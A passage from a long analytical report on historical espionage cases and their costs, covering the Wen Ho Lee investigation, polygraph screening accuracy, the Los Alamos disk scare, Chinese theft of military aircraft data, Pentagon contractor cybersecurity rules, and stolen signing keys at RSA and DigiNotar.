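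Nicholas Rostow, the committee's former deputy staff director, replied that its important findings rested almost entirely on classified information. That may be so, and it would explain why the public text looks thin, but the intelligence agencies also had access to secret files and reached a more cautious conclusion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *House Report on Spying Leans Toward Dire Side*, two senior Energy Department officials had given the Senate sharply different estimates of the damage, and the committee relied mainly on the more alarming one.

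The evidence that China developed its warheads independently also comes from weak sources. In July 1999 the Chinese government denied the thefts and said that it had mastered small warheads and the neutron bomb through its own efforts. Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist who had visited Chinese weapons laboratories, also argued that China had made important advances alone. His Chinese hosts told him that work on small warheads began in the 1970s, failed for lack of supercomputers, and succeeded in a test in September 1992, but they had reasons to say so whether or not it was true.

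The different claims in the affair have very different support:

- **Established:** Some classified information about American warheads, including the W88, reached China. Even the experts who thought that China might have made its progress alone accepted this.
- **Probable:** Espionage supplied part of it, and it saved Chinese designers some time by showing them which approaches worked. The Soviet atomic project had received the same kind of help from its spies.
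- **Never shown:** Nobody has publicly demonstrated who passed on the W88 information, which laboratory or contractor it came from, whether China had blueprints, or whether it copied any American warhead.

Some critics also doubted that stolen designs would much help a country that had stopped testing. Senators Byron Dorgan and Arlen Specter used this argument in 1999 to support a treaty banning nuclear tests. It applies less well to information that China already had by 1988, because China kept testing for another eight years. In October 2000 the press reported that the FBI had turned its attention to the Pentagon and its contractors, because intelligence analysts now thought that China had stolen more missile technology than warhead secrets.

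### The case against Wen Ho Lee

On December 23, 1998, the day Lee returned from a family emergency in Taiwan, the Energy Department gave him a polygraph test. A polygraph records physical reactions such as heart rate during questioning, and an examiner judges from the charts whether the answers were truthful. The examiners told Lee that he had passed. The department's polygraph manager and the FBI later reread the charts and disagreed with the examiners. The FBI gave him a second test in February 1999 and said he failed.

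During the first test, Lee disclosed that two Chinese weapons scientists had come to his hotel room in 1988 and asked him about a detail of warhead design. He said he had told them he did not know the answer, and that he had left the meeting out of his trip report because he was afraid of getting into trouble.

On March 7, 1999, two FBI agents told Lee that he had failed the December polygraph test, pressed him to confess and threatened him with electrocution. Robert Vrooman, who had run counterintelligence at Los Alamos, had listened to an interview with Lee two days earlier and said that he and the agents were convinced afterward that Lee was not a spy. The laboratory fired Lee on March 8, and the press named him as the suspect in the W88 case.

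Investigators then searched Lee's office with his consent and unexpectedly found that he had moved files from the laboratory's secure computers to its open network and copied files onto portable tapes. The files included programs for simulating nuclear explosions, which are close to a working copy of the laboratory's knowledge. The Department of Justice review described a tape he made in 1997 as one of the most significant copies of nuclear secrets.

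Lee said that he had wanted backups in case the computer system changed or crashed. He had given the files obvious names and kept a notebook on how to download them, which fits his explanation better than it fits spying. He admitted that moving the files and making the tapes broke the security rules, but pointed out that the files had carried a provisional label, "Protected as Restricted Data", and that officials had classified them only after he was fired. Some officials said that no outsider appeared to have opened the programs on the open network. Investigators found that someone at a university in Los Angeles had used his password in 1994, and his daughter testified that she had logged in to play a computer game.

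In December 1999 the government charged Lee with 59 felonies for mishandling nuclear weapons information. He spent nine months in solitary confinement without bail, according to Fox News' *Justice Department Releases Report on Wen Ho Lee Probe*. On September 13, 2000, he pleaded guilty to one count and prosecutors dropped the other 58. The judge apologized to him in court, and he left jail.

Vrooman and others said that investigators had singled Lee out because he was of Chinese descent. The best evidence for this is a June 1995 plan in which an Energy Department investigator proposed starting with US citizens of Chinese heritage who had worked on the design, reasoning that China preferred to recruit such people.

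The Bellows team's review for the Department of Justice found no racial bias and concluded that nobody had carried out that part of the plan. The investigators chose files by access to W88 information, travel to China and contact with Chinese visitors, and nine of the 20 Livermore employees on their list had been born in the United States. They had also heard Lee's name early because of his 1982 telephone call. These facts make it unlikely that ethnicity alone put him on the list. But the Bellows team accepted, as the ordinary view of experienced agents, that China preferred to recruit ethnic Chinese, which was part of what the critics objected to. Scientists with relatives or colleagues in China are also more likely to travel there, so the travel and contact criteria may have had an effect similar to selecting by ethnicity.

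The Bellows team did not review the criminal case after March 1999, so its finding does not cover the decision to bring 59 charges or the conditions in which Lee was held.

### Reorganization and lie detectors

The laboratories did have serious security problems. The Rudman panel reviewed 20 years of warnings and called the Energy Department "a dysfunctional bureaucracy that has proven it is incapable of reforming itself". The department had resisted a February 1998 presidential order to improve its counterintelligence. The panel also said that leaders in Congress and the administration had "resorted to simplification and hyperbole".

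Congress followed the panel's main advice and created the National Nuclear Security Administration, a partly independent agency inside the Energy Department, which opened on March 1, 2000. Bill Richardson, the energy secretary, had opposed an independent agency, and his plan for it let some officials hold posts in both the agency and the department. Most members of a House panel thought this would break the new law. It is hard to say how much safer the change made the laboratories' secrets.

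Some of the response was cheap. The Energy Department's counterintelligence budget rose from $7.6 million in 1998 to $15.6 million in 1999, and Richardson asked for $31.2 million for 2000. Congress also restricted visits by scientists from countries the department listed as sensitive, although the publicly known cases involved American scientists. Richardson began granting exceptions to the restrictions in December 1999. Panofsky objected that the Cox Committee had listed the losses from scientific contact with China but never weighed them against the benefits.

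Polygraph testing affected many more people. Congress expanded the program from about 800 Energy Department employees to 13,000 in October 1999 and to about 20,000 the following year (Congressional Research Service, 2003). Laboratory employees objected, and in 2001 Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences whether the tests worked.

The National Research Council gave its answer in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The report's best-known example is a hypothetical agency that tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies, and it assumes that the spies do nothing to fool the test. An examiner has to decide how suspicious a chart must look before someone fails. The table shows the results the same test would give at two thresholds.

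| Result | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to spare loyal employees |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail (true alarms) | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail (false alarms) | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

With the first threshold, the agency catches eight spies but has to investigate 1,606 people, about 200 for every spy among them. The list is that long because the test wrongly fails 16 percent of the 9,990 loyal employees. The second threshold makes the list short enough to investigate, but most of the spies pass. Better examiners could improve both results somewhat, but the problem would remain because the agency is looking for a few spies among thousands of loyal people.

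At the sensitive setting, testing the Energy Department's 20,000 employees would produce about 3,200 false alarms even if none of them were spies. Real results would probably be worse. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) explains that most of the evidence on accuracy comes from questions about a specific crime, where the examiner knows what to ask. The Academies concluded that the government should not rely on polygraphs to screen its staff.

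Supporters of polygraph testing can argue that it also deters spying and leads some people to confess, benefits the example does not count. Both are possible, but testing also produces false accusations, which can end the careers of skilled employees. The tests also missed Ames twice. Lee's case shows how much depends on the examiner, since officials first read his charts as a pass and later decided the same charts were not.

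### Two disks that never existed

Security alarms at Los Alamos continued after the reforms. In 2000 the laboratory lost track of two hard drives that belonged to an emergency response team and contained sensitive nuclear information. The energy secretary ordered a separate review, *Science and Security*, a year after Rudman's.

In the summer of 2004 an inventory at Los Alamos showed that two classified computer disks were missing, and a laser accident injured an intern. On July 16 the laboratory's director suspended nearly all operations because of security and safety concerns. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*, thousands of employees stopped their normal work to search for the disks and take security training. The laboratory fired two people. Many employees went back to work after a month, but the laboratory did not fully reopen until early 2005.

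By then the Energy Department had concluded that the two disks had never existed and that someone had only recorded bar codes for them. The Associated Press' *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005) reports that the FBI reached the same conclusion in its own investigation. This false report of a loss was the opposite of the error in the Navy's audits, which had missed John Walker's theft.

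The laboratory estimated that the shutdown cost $121 million, and the National Nuclear Security Administration estimated up to $370 million. *Stand-Down of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a report by the GAO, the investigative office of Congress, concluded that neither figure gave the true total. It also found that the shutdown had affected almost all of the laboratory's most important programs, although these had since recovered. Even the lower figure is nearly four times the counterintelligence budget that Richardson had requested for the whole department for 2000.

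Not all of this money went on the missing disks. The laboratory was also dealing with the laser accident, and some of the safety work may have been useful. The poor records were a weakness too, since a laboratory that cannot tell whether a disk exists would have trouble noticing a theft. Still, the security training did not end the incidents. In 2006 a contract employee unlawfully took classified information out of the laboratory, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008).

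A security program can cost the most when its staff are investigating a theft they cannot confirm. The Navy could replace the keys that Walker had sold, but searchers cannot finish looking for a disk that was never made, and investigators cannot easily clear a suspect when they do not know what was stolen. Uncertainty can also increase the pressure to act, since no official wants to call off a search too early.

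Ignoring unconfirmed thefts would not have been better, since the search that exposed Ames also began with unexplained losses. But the W88 investigators missed simple checks that would have clarified what they were looking for. If the FBI had asked the weapons designers for their two pages in 1995, it would have known that the leak could have come from places far beyond Los Alamos.

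## Aircraft designs taken from defense contractors, 2003 to 2026

In September 2003 intruders broke into computers at Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-22 and F-35 fighters. Shawn Carpenter, a security analyst at the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory, helped investigate, and a few months later he saw a very similar attack on Sandia. He traced the attacks to Guangdong, in southern China, and found some of the stolen files, including specifications for a system that the Army used to plan helicopter missions. Sandia fired him for pursuing the intruders outside its network. American investigators called the campaign Titan Rain. Time told Carpenter's story in *The Invasion of the Chinese Cyberspies* (2005).

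The aircraft makers had lost real files and often could not tell which ones, whereas Los Alamos had spent months looking for two disks that never existed.

### Why design data sat on ordinary networks

The American government spends billions of dollars a year protecting its classified networks, but most of the data needed to build and maintain an aircraft is unclassified. Officials classify what would help an enemy most, such as how far away a radar can detect a stealth fighter. Maintenance manuals, wiring diagrams, drawings of parts and test plans have to reach thousands of mechanics and suppliers, many of whom have no clearance. Contractors kept these files on ordinary business networks connected to the internet.

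The main legal protection was export control, which forbids sending military technical data abroad without a license. Many manuals for the C-17, a large military transport made by Boeing, also carried a notice limiting them to the Defense Department and its contractors. Such a notice works only if people obey it, so it does not stop an intruder.

One of these files may be of little use, but a large set describes most of an aircraft. Deborah Kidwell, a historian for the Air Force's investigative service, writes in *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government* that much of the C-17 material was neither classified nor export-controlled, but that together it let China reverse engineer many components. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, told senators in June 2013 that he was fairly confident that classified F-35 data was protected, but not that the rest was.

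Classifying everything would have closed the gap, but every supplier would then have needed clearances, guarded rooms and a separate network. Many small firms would probably have stopped working on military aircraft.

### How much F-35 data the intruders took

*Computer Spies Breach Fighter-Jet Project* (Siobhan Gorman, August Cole and Yochi Dreazen, Wall Street Journal, April 2009) reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35's design and electronics. Former officials said the attacks went back to at least 2007, seemed to come from China, and entered through the networks of two or three contractors. The intruders encrypted the data as they removed it, so investigators could not tell exactly what they had taken. The program kept its most sensitive data, on flight controls and sensors, on computers with no internet connection. Lockheed said it knew of no loss of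 classified information.

In January 2015 Der Spiegel published NSA documents that Edward Snowden had copied. In one presentation, the agency's analysts estimated that Chinese hackers had taken about 50 terabytes from American military and contractor networks. They listed the F-35, the F-22 and the B-2 bomber among the targets. For the F-35, they mentioned the number and types of radar modules, as well as detailed engine schematics that included methods for cooling the exhaust. They put the cost of assessing the damage and rebuilding networks at more than $100 million.

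An internal NSA presentation is better evidence than anonymous officials talking to reporters, but its figure of 50 terabytes covers the whole campaign, and the analysts did not show how much of that data concerned the F-35. The two accounts probably describe some of the same intrusions, so adding their totals could count some data twice.

In a later and much smaller theft, an intruder had access from July 2016 to the network of an Australian aerospace firm with about 50 employees, four levels down the chain of subcontractors. Mitchell Clarke of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, described the case in an October 2017 conference talk that ZDNet reported. The intruder took about 30 gigabytes of export-controlled data on the F-35, two other military aircraft, a guided bomb kit and several Australian warships. The firm had one IT employee, had left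 default passwords on services open to the internet, and had gone a year without installing an available fix for its help-desk software. The Australian authorities learned of the breach only in November 2016, from a partner organization. The responsible minister said that the data was not classified and that he did not know who had taken it.

Lockheed could have lost these files even if its own security had been perfect, because the F-35 program has more than a thousand suppliers in several countries, and a thief can target the least secure one that holds the drawing he wants. Lockheed did stop at least one serious attack, in 2011, when intruders used information stolen from RSA, the maker of its login tokens.

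### How Su Bin chose the files

The Boeing theft has the fullest public record because one of the thieves, Su Bin, lived in Canada and the FBI read his e-mails. Su, a Chinese citizen, owned Lode-Tech, which sold equipment for aircraft cable harnesses. In *Su Bin, Lode-Tech, And Privatizing Cyber Espionage In The PRC* (2014), the security researcher Jeffrey Carr notes that Lode-Tech distributed the products of an American firm that supplied most of the big missile programs, and had shared exhibition space with Boeing in Beijing. Su therefore knew the industry's people and products.

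In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin*, Su admitted that from October 2008 to 2014 he worked with two men in China who broke into company networks. On December 14, 2009, he e-mailed one of them the names and positions of American executives under the heading "Target". Three days later he sent details of four people at a European company. The hackers wrote e-mails that seemed to come from someone the recipient knew, with a link that installed malicious software, according to The Washington Times (2019). They got into Boeing's network in January 2010.

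Once inside, the hacker e-mailed Su lists of the files he could see, one of them 1,381 pages long, and asked which were important. Su sent back a list of 1,467 pages with 146 files and folders highlighted in yellow. These figures come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016). Su could choose from the victim's own index, whereas the Soviet collectors of the 1970s had needed designers in Moscow to guess which Western documents existed.

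The hackers sent the copied files through servers in at least three countries, including one that was not friendly to the United States. The files then went to Hong Kong or Macau, and someone carried them from there into mainland China. Su translated some of them and showed C-17 files to experts in China, who told him they had never seen such material.

The group also took data on other aircraft. In April 2010 the hacker sent Su photographs of a training presentation on the launcher that pushes missiles out of the F-22's internal weapons bay. In 2012 Su translated parts of the F-35's flight test plan. The hackers listed 32 American projects in their reports, according to The Register's *FBI* (2014). They also claimed to control the website of a joint Russian-Indian missile program and to be waiting for a chance to gain further access.

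### How reliable the hackers' report is

In a report on the Boeing operation, one of the hackers told the other that they had found 18 domains and about 10,000 machines in the company's network and had obtained 65 gigabytes of data, or 630,000 files in 85,000 folders. The material included drawings of the wings, tail and fuselage and documents on flight tests. He put the cost of the operation at 2.7 million yuan over one year and the cost of developing the C-17 at $3.4 billion.

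The hackers wanted more money, so the report was partly an advertisement. Noel Neeman, the FBI agent who wrote the complaint, warned that they might have exaggerated their success, although he saw evidence that they had succeeded to some degree (cyberinfocts, 2014). The best confirmation is a long list of files in one of the e-mails, which matched the folders on Boeing's servers in detail. Neeman took this as proof that the data came directly from Boeing. The list shows that the hackers got into Boeing's servers and which files they could see, but not how much they copied.

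Later accounts repeat the hackers' claim as fact. Kidwell, for example, writes that the group stole more than 630,000 files. In 2016, prosecutors gave the hackers' claim as 85,000 files, perhaps confusing files with folders. Nextgov's *Chinese man accused of nicking data on C-17 U.S. military cargo plane* (2014) reports that investigators found no evidence that the C-17 data included classified information, although the hackers boasted of reaching a "secret network".

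It is also uncertain how long the break-in went undetected. Jim Sciutto's book *The Shadow War*, as quoted by OODA Loop, gives three years. The public court papers do not explain how the investigation began. Boeing's firewalls and intrusion detection did not stop the theft, though the hackers complained that the company's network was harder than they had expected. The hackers made the mistake of using ordinary e-mail services such as Gmail, whose contents American prosecutors can obtain with a court order.

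In 2014 Carr read the complaint as evidence that a businessman was acting as a broker for hackers for hire. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced*, later court papers show that the two hackers were Chinese military officers and that the group addressed reports to the Second Department of the General Staff, which ran military intelligence. Su also hoped to sell the data to Chinese aircraft companies, though he said he never received any money.

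Canadian police arrested Su in June 2014. He pleaded guilty in March 2016, and that July a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison. Prosecutors had asked for 57 months and Su for 30. His two partners stayed in China, and prosecutors never named them publicly.

### What the theft cost and what the files were worth

The thieves spent very little by any estimate. The 2.7 million yuan was worth about $400,000 in 2010. Some accounts give $439,000 or $393,000, evidently the same sum converted at later exchange rates. The hackers also wrote that they had received about $1 million to build a team and infrastructure outside China, according to Pierluigi Paganini in *Chinese Executive charged of hacking on Boeing and other defense contractors* (2014). That money probably also paid for other operations, so $1 million is a cautious upper estimate for the C-17 theft.

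The value of the files is much harder to estimate. The hackers' report implies a comparison between their costs and the $3.4 billion spent on the aircraft, though it gives no ratio. The Washington Times puts the development cost at about $40 billion, which probably includes building the planes. In court, the Air Force valued only seven manuals. Colonel Amanda Myers, who managed the C-17 program, multiplied the number of pages by the hours an engineer needed for each page and by $200 an hour, which came to at least $1.53 million at 2010 prices. Su's expert, who had not read the manuals, estimated about $742,000.

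| What the thieves' costs are compared with | Amount | Multiple of $400,000 | Multiple of $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven manuals, Su's expert | $742,000 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Seven manuals, Air Force | $1.53 million | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| C-17 development, hackers' report | $3.4 billion | 8,500 | 3,400 |

People repeat the last row most often, but it is the least useful. The $3.4 billion paid for more than the files. It also paid for flight tests, factory tools, failed attempts and the training of engineers, none of which can be copied from a server. The hackers may not have had all the files they claimed. Their cost figure probably left out the officers' salaries and the tools that other operations had already paid for, and certainly left out what China had to spend before it could use the data.

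The cost of writing a document is a doubtful measure of its value to a thief. John Korstian, who wrote the F-35's flight test plan at Lockheed, testified that the plan took 59,959 hours of work, or about $12 million at the C-17 rate of $200 an hour. But a Chinese company testing a different aircraft would still have to write its own plan. The stolen one would save it some of the work of deciding what to test and perhaps help it avoid a few mistakes.

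The first two rows are therefore more informative. If China had needed only those seven manuals, the theft would have roughly paid for itself, and the manuals were a tiny fraction of what the hackers said they had. There is no comparable evidence for a return of several thousand to one. The low cost of the theft still matters for any break-even analysis, because a defender who doubled it would have added only a few hundred thousand dollars to the hackers' expenses.

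### China's denials

The Chinese government denied the thefts. Its embassy rejected the 2009 allegations, and its foreign ministry called the claims in Der Spiegel groundless. Appearing with Barack Obama in September 2015, Xi Jinping said that China "strongly opposes and combats the theft of commercial secrets", as quoted in AFP's *Chinese national admits hacking US defense firms* (2016). The two presidents agreed not to support hacking to steal intellectual property for the benefit of companies, so either government could keep the agreement and still spy on military programs.

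After Su's guilty plea, an editorial in the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, expressed doubt about the case but said that if Su had spied, he deserved the country's gratitude. This was not an admission, but it makes the official denials a little less convincing. In Su's case, the denials also conflict with a signed confession and the e-mails behind it. The public evidence that China was responsible for the F-35 intrusions of 2007 and 2008 is weaker, because it consists of the NSA's conclusions without the underlying data.

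### What the resemblance proves

Many people infer from photographs what China gained. China's J-20 fighter, which first flew in January 2011, looks somewhat like the F-22, and the FC-31, also called the J-31, looks much like the F-35. The Y-20 transport resembles the C-17. In AIN's *Cyber Warfare Episode Plays Out in Court Case* (2016), the aviation journalist Reuben Johnson attributes the Y-20, and partly the FC-31, to the data from Su. He adds that Shenyang, which built the FC-31, had until then mostly copied Russian fighters.

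The dates do not fit this claim well. China had approved the Y-20 by about 2007, and the aircraft first flew in January 2013, only three years after the hackers entered Boeing's network. The Y-20's designers must have settled its overall shape before they saw any C-17 files. The FC-31 first flew in October 2012, five months after Su e-mailed the translated F-35 test plan. If stolen data shaped that fighter, it more likely came from the earlier intrusions that the Wall Street Journal reported.

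The shape is also the part of an aircraft that a rival can most easily study without stealing anything. Lockheed's prototype of the F-22 flew in 1990, and photographers recorded it from many angles. Designers who want to hide an aircraft from radar also face the same physical problem, and many arrive at slanted tails and weapons bays inside the fuselage. Unlike the F-22, the J-20 has small wings in front of its main ones.

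Stolen files could have helped with things that photographs do not show, such as the landing gear, flight controls and the system for dropping cargo by parachute. The hackers claimed to have documents on all three, and these would still have been useful after 2010. Kidwell may well be right that China reverse engineered many C-17 components, but she gives no example.

The Y-20 entered service in 2016, about nine years after its approval. The C-17 had taken 14 years, according to the hackers. Theft could have saved at most the difference of about five years, and other factors explain much of that gap. The Y-20 flew with existing Russian engines, while budget disputes and technical trouble had delayed the C-17 by years.

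### Gilli and Gilli on the limits of imitation

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, *International Security*, 2019) argues that stealing a design now helps an imitator much less than it used to, because designs have become more complex. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, while the F-22 has about 1.7 million and the F-35 more than 5 million. More parts and more code can interfere with one another in more ways, and engineers find most of these problems only when they build and test the aircraft. Much of what an organization learns by solving them is tacit knowledge, which a thief cannot copy from a server. A rival can use the stolen documents only if it already has laboratories, suppliers and engineers of nearly the same quality, and these take decades to build.

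"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet," a 2019 paper by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, compares Germany's response to the British battleship Dreadnought with China's attempt to match the F-22. Before the First World War, Germany built an equivalent to the Dreadnought within about three years, because its shipyards and gun makers already did similar work. China had far more information about the F-22 than Germany had about the Dreadnought, yet the J-20 entered service in 2017 with engines less powerful than its designers wanted and, in their view, with weaker stealth than the F-22.

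Engines are the best evidence for the argument that stolen designs cannot replace manufacturing experience. A turbine blade in a modern fighter works in gas hotter than the melting point of its metal. It survives because the manufacturer grows it as a single crystal with tiny internal channels for cooling air. A drawing shows where the channels go, but a factory needs years of practice before most of its blades are usable. Chinese engineers could take apart the engines of the Russian Su-27 fighters that China bought in the 1990s, but they still struggled for many years to make a reliable equivalent. Similarly, stolen information helped East Germany least in the industries where it lagged furthest.

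Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh challenged the argument later in 2019 in *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers*, an exchange of letters in the same journal. A single fighter is a narrow basis for a general rule, and the F-22 is especially hard to imitate. China also did not have to match it, because a less stealthy aircraft with good missiles, built in large numbers and flown close to home, might serve its purposes well.

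Stolen designs can also help an enemy jam or detect an aircraft, a use that the argument about imitation does not address. Useful details include the number of modules in the F-35's radar and the way the aircraft cools its exhaust. Exploiting them requires good engineers, but not a factory able to build an F-35. If China mainly wanted the designs for this purpose, the quality of the J-20's engines is weak evidence of the theft's value.

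### Chinese aircraft since 2019

China has made much progress since the Gillis wrote. In its 2022 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon said that the J-20 had switched to Chinese WS-10 engines by the end of 2021 and that a Chinese engine for the Y-20 was in flight tests. A J-20 that appeared to have two of the more powerful WS-15 engines flew in 2023. China presented the J-35A, a developed form of the FC-31, in November 2024, and in September 2025 it released footage of a naval J-35 taking off from an aircraft carrier by catapult. In December 2024 two new tailless aircraft appeared over Chinese cities, and neither looked like any American aircraft then in public view.

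Outsiders cannot measure the thrust of these engines or how many hours they last between overhauls, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain. The F-22 has had an engine in the WS-15's class since 2005, which suggests a lag of about two decades. That lag fits the Gillis' claim that theft does not give quick parity, but it fits less well with the idea that the gap is permanent. The tailless aircraft also show that Chinese designers can do more than copy.

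It is unclear how much theft contributed to China's progress, because China also spent heavily on its own industry. In 2016 it merged its engine makers into one state company with 96,000 employees and 50 billion yuan (about $7.5 billion) in capital. Meanwhile, Chinese intelligence kept trying to steal engine technology. In 2018 American agents arranged the arrest in Belgium of Xu Yanjun, a Ministry of State Security officer who was trying to get General Electric's methods for making composite fan blades. A judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022. General Electric had worked with the FBI and gave the employee Xu was cultivating harmless documents to pass on.

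The stolen files probably saved Chinese designers some work on components and gave them design targets, while the engines probably came mainly from decades of practice.

### New rules for contractors

In November 2013, the Defense Department added a clause to its contracts that required firms to protect unclassified technical data. A stricter version gave them until the end of 2017 to adopt 110 security practices from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and required them to report intrusions within 72 hours, but contractors judged their own compliance.

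Weeks after that deadline, in January and February 2018, hackers took 614 gigabytes from a contractor working for the Navy, including plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile. The Washington Post reported the theft that June and attributed it to the Chinese government. This contractor, too, had kept the material on an unclassified network. In July 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that contractors were still not consistently following the rules and that some, for example, did not require a second proof of identity at login.

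The department's answer was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, which it announced in 2019 and simplified in 2021. It has three levels:

- **Level 1** covers firms with only basic contract information, which check themselves every year.
- **Level 2** covers firms that hold sensitive technical data. They must follow the same 110 practices as before, but most of them will need an outside assessor to confirm it every three years.
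- **Level 3** adds 24 further practices for the programs that foreign states want most, and government assessors do the checking.

In the final rule of October 2024, the department estimated the cost to companies at about $4 billion a year, or $42 billion over twenty years after discounting. The annual cost exceeds the hackers' estimate of what it cost to develop the C-17, but it is spread over more than 200,000 firms. A small firm at Level 2 would pay about $105,000 for each three-year cycle of outside assessment.

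The real cost is higher because the department left out the price of adopting the 110 practices, reasoning that firms were already required to follow them. That is correct accounting, but many firms were not following them, and for those firms certification means paying for new equipment and staff as well as an assessment. Some will pass the cost on to the government in higher prices, and others may give up defense work, which would also slow the programs they supply.

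The requirement began to appear in new contracts on November 10, 2025, mostly as self-assessment. Under the rule's schedule, outside assessments at Level 2 become a general condition from November 10, 2026, Level 3 follows a year later, and the rules reach all relevant contracts in November 2028. As of October 2026, most of the system that the $4 billion is supposed to pay for has not started.

### Whether the rules work

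There is good evidence that self-assessment does not work. MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Massachusetts, gave itself a score of 104 on the Defense Department's scale, which runs from minus 203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired put the score at minus 142, but the company did not correct its report for almost a year. In March 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claims. The case supports the decision to send in outside assessors, but it involves only one firm.

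There is no evidence yet that certified firms lose less data. In December 2021 the GAO criticized the department for not having worked out how to measure the program's effectiveness, and in January 2025 the inspector general found flaws in how the department approved assessors. The Australian case suggests that basic measures would stop some thefts, since the intruder got in through an old flaw and the firm had left default passwords in place. Boeing, however, already had much of what the rules require, and hackers still got in.

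Counting reported intrusions will not settle the question either, because a firm that improves its monitoring will find more break-ins. The number of reports may therefore rise in the first years even if thieves are taking less.

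## Master keys stolen from technology companies, 2010 to 2026

A technology supplier often holds a small secret that protects all its customers, so a foreign service that steals it can get past every customer's defenses. RSA supplied login devices to tens of millions of people, and data stolen from it helped intruders attack Lockheed Martin in 2011.

### How one key opens many accounts

When someone signs in to an email service, a login system checks the password and issues a token, a short digital record of who the user is and how long the permission lasts. The login system signs the token with a signing key that nobody else should have. The mail server then checks the signature instead of the password, using a matching public number that anyone may have because it can verify signatures but not make them.

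Someone with a copy of the signing key can therefore write a token in any user's name. The mail server cannot tell this token from a real one unless it also checks whether the login system issued it. The thief needs neither the user's password nor the phone used to confirm logins, and changing the password does not stop the thief.

A token seed protects a different kind of login. RSA's SecurID is a small fob that shows a six-digit number that changes about every 60 seconds. Ladkin (2021), in *The RSA Hack, Ten Years On*, explains that the customer's computers generate numbers by the same method, so the two can be compared at login. Both start from the same secret number, the seed. Each seed works for only one person's fob, and a thief usually needs a password as well. But if the manufacturer keeps a copy of every seed in one file, a thief who steals that file has the seeds for all of its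 customers.

Like the key lists that John Walker sold, these secrets lose their value once the owner replaces them. Some owners can replace them in an hour, while others have to mail new devices to millions of people.

### Google, RSA and Lockheed

In January 2010 Google announced that attackers in China had broken into its network. The campaign, known as Operation Aurora, hit more than two dozen companies. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), Google's investigators later said the intruders wanted to know where the source code for account logins was, which engineers worked on it, and where companies kept the keys that protect logins.

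Western governments were probably using stolen keys too. Stuxnet, a program discovered in mid-2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, carried valid signatures made with the keys of two Taiwanese hardware companies. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel.

RSA, then a division of the storage company EMC, disclosed in March 2011 that hackers had taken information about SecurID. WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told* reports that an analyst was already tracking the intruders while they were still searching the company's computers, and almost caught up with them. The intruders still got the SecurID seeds, because copying a file takes only minutes.

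RSA did not tell the public exactly what it had lost. That summer, a report on BreachExchange, a mailing list about data breaches, could only repeat speculation that the seeds had been stolen. Customers kept using their fobs, and in May hackers attacked Lockheed. Lockheed called the stolen RSA data "a direct contributing factor", according to The Register's *Stolen RSA data used to hack defense contractor* (2011). The hackers had apparently worked out the login code of a contractor with access to Lockheed's systems. Lockheed said it had stopped them before they took any program data. Reports also named another defense firm, L-3 Communications, but RSA's chairman said that Lockheed was the only confirmed case.

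RSA offered to replace the fobs of high-risk customers in June, nearly three months after it disclosed the theft. Unusually for a stolen key, the known harm came after RSA had discovered the theft, because it could not change the secrets inside fobs that customers already had.

EMC spent $66 million on the RSA SecurID breach between April and June 2011, according to *RSA SecurID Breach Cost $66 Million* (Schwartz, 2011). The money paid for new fobs and for monitoring customers' transactions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EMC spends $66 million to clean up RSA SecureID*. The figure excludes EMC's costs in March, when the investigation began, and customers' own costs.

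WIRED blames Chinese spies for the RSA theft, as did the head of the NSA in Senate testimony in 2012. Pixel Envy's *Inside the 2011 RSA Breach*, a commentary on WIRED's account, cautions that such attacks are hard to attribute with confidence. Google's analysts have linked the groups behind Aurora and the RSA theft to the one that used Microsoft's key in 2023.

### DigiNotar

A browser decides whether a website is genuine by checking its certificate, a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a particular public key belongs to a site such as google.com. Browsers trust more than a hundred authorities' master keys, called root keys, and in 2011 almost any of these authorities could vouch for any site.

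DigiNotar was a small Dutch certificate authority whose customers included much of the Dutch government. An intruder entered its network in June 2011 and began issuing false certificates in July. DigiNotar noticed after about a month, revoked the certificates it could find, and told nobody. At the end of August, an Iranian Gmail user asked on a Google forum why his browser, Chrome, was warning him about Google's site. Google had built a list of its real keys into Chrome, so the browser detected the fake certificate.

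The security firm Fox-IT counted 531 false certificates and found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had received the false Google certificate in August. Whoever controlled the connection could have read those users' email. A person who claimed to be a young Iranian acting alone took responsibility. The person may have broken in alone, but diverting the traffic of so many Iranians probably required help from someone who controlled the country's networks.

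DigiNotar kept its signing keys in hardware modules, sealed devices that sign without revealing the key, so the intruder may never have copied one. Fox-IT found signs that staff had left the modules' activation cards in place, which would let anyone who controlled the computers request signatures. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days. The Dutch government took over its operations and had to replace certificates on public websites, and the company went bankrupt on September 20. Its American owner had bought it that January for about 10 million euros.

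### Gemalto's SIM cards

Gemalto, based in the Netherlands, made about two billion SIM cards a year. Each card has its own secret key, shared with the phone operator, which is used to encrypt calls between the phone and the network. Anyone with the key and a recording of the radio signal can decrypt the call without the operator's help, even years later. No master key covered all the cards, but manufacturers sent the individual keys to operators in large batches.

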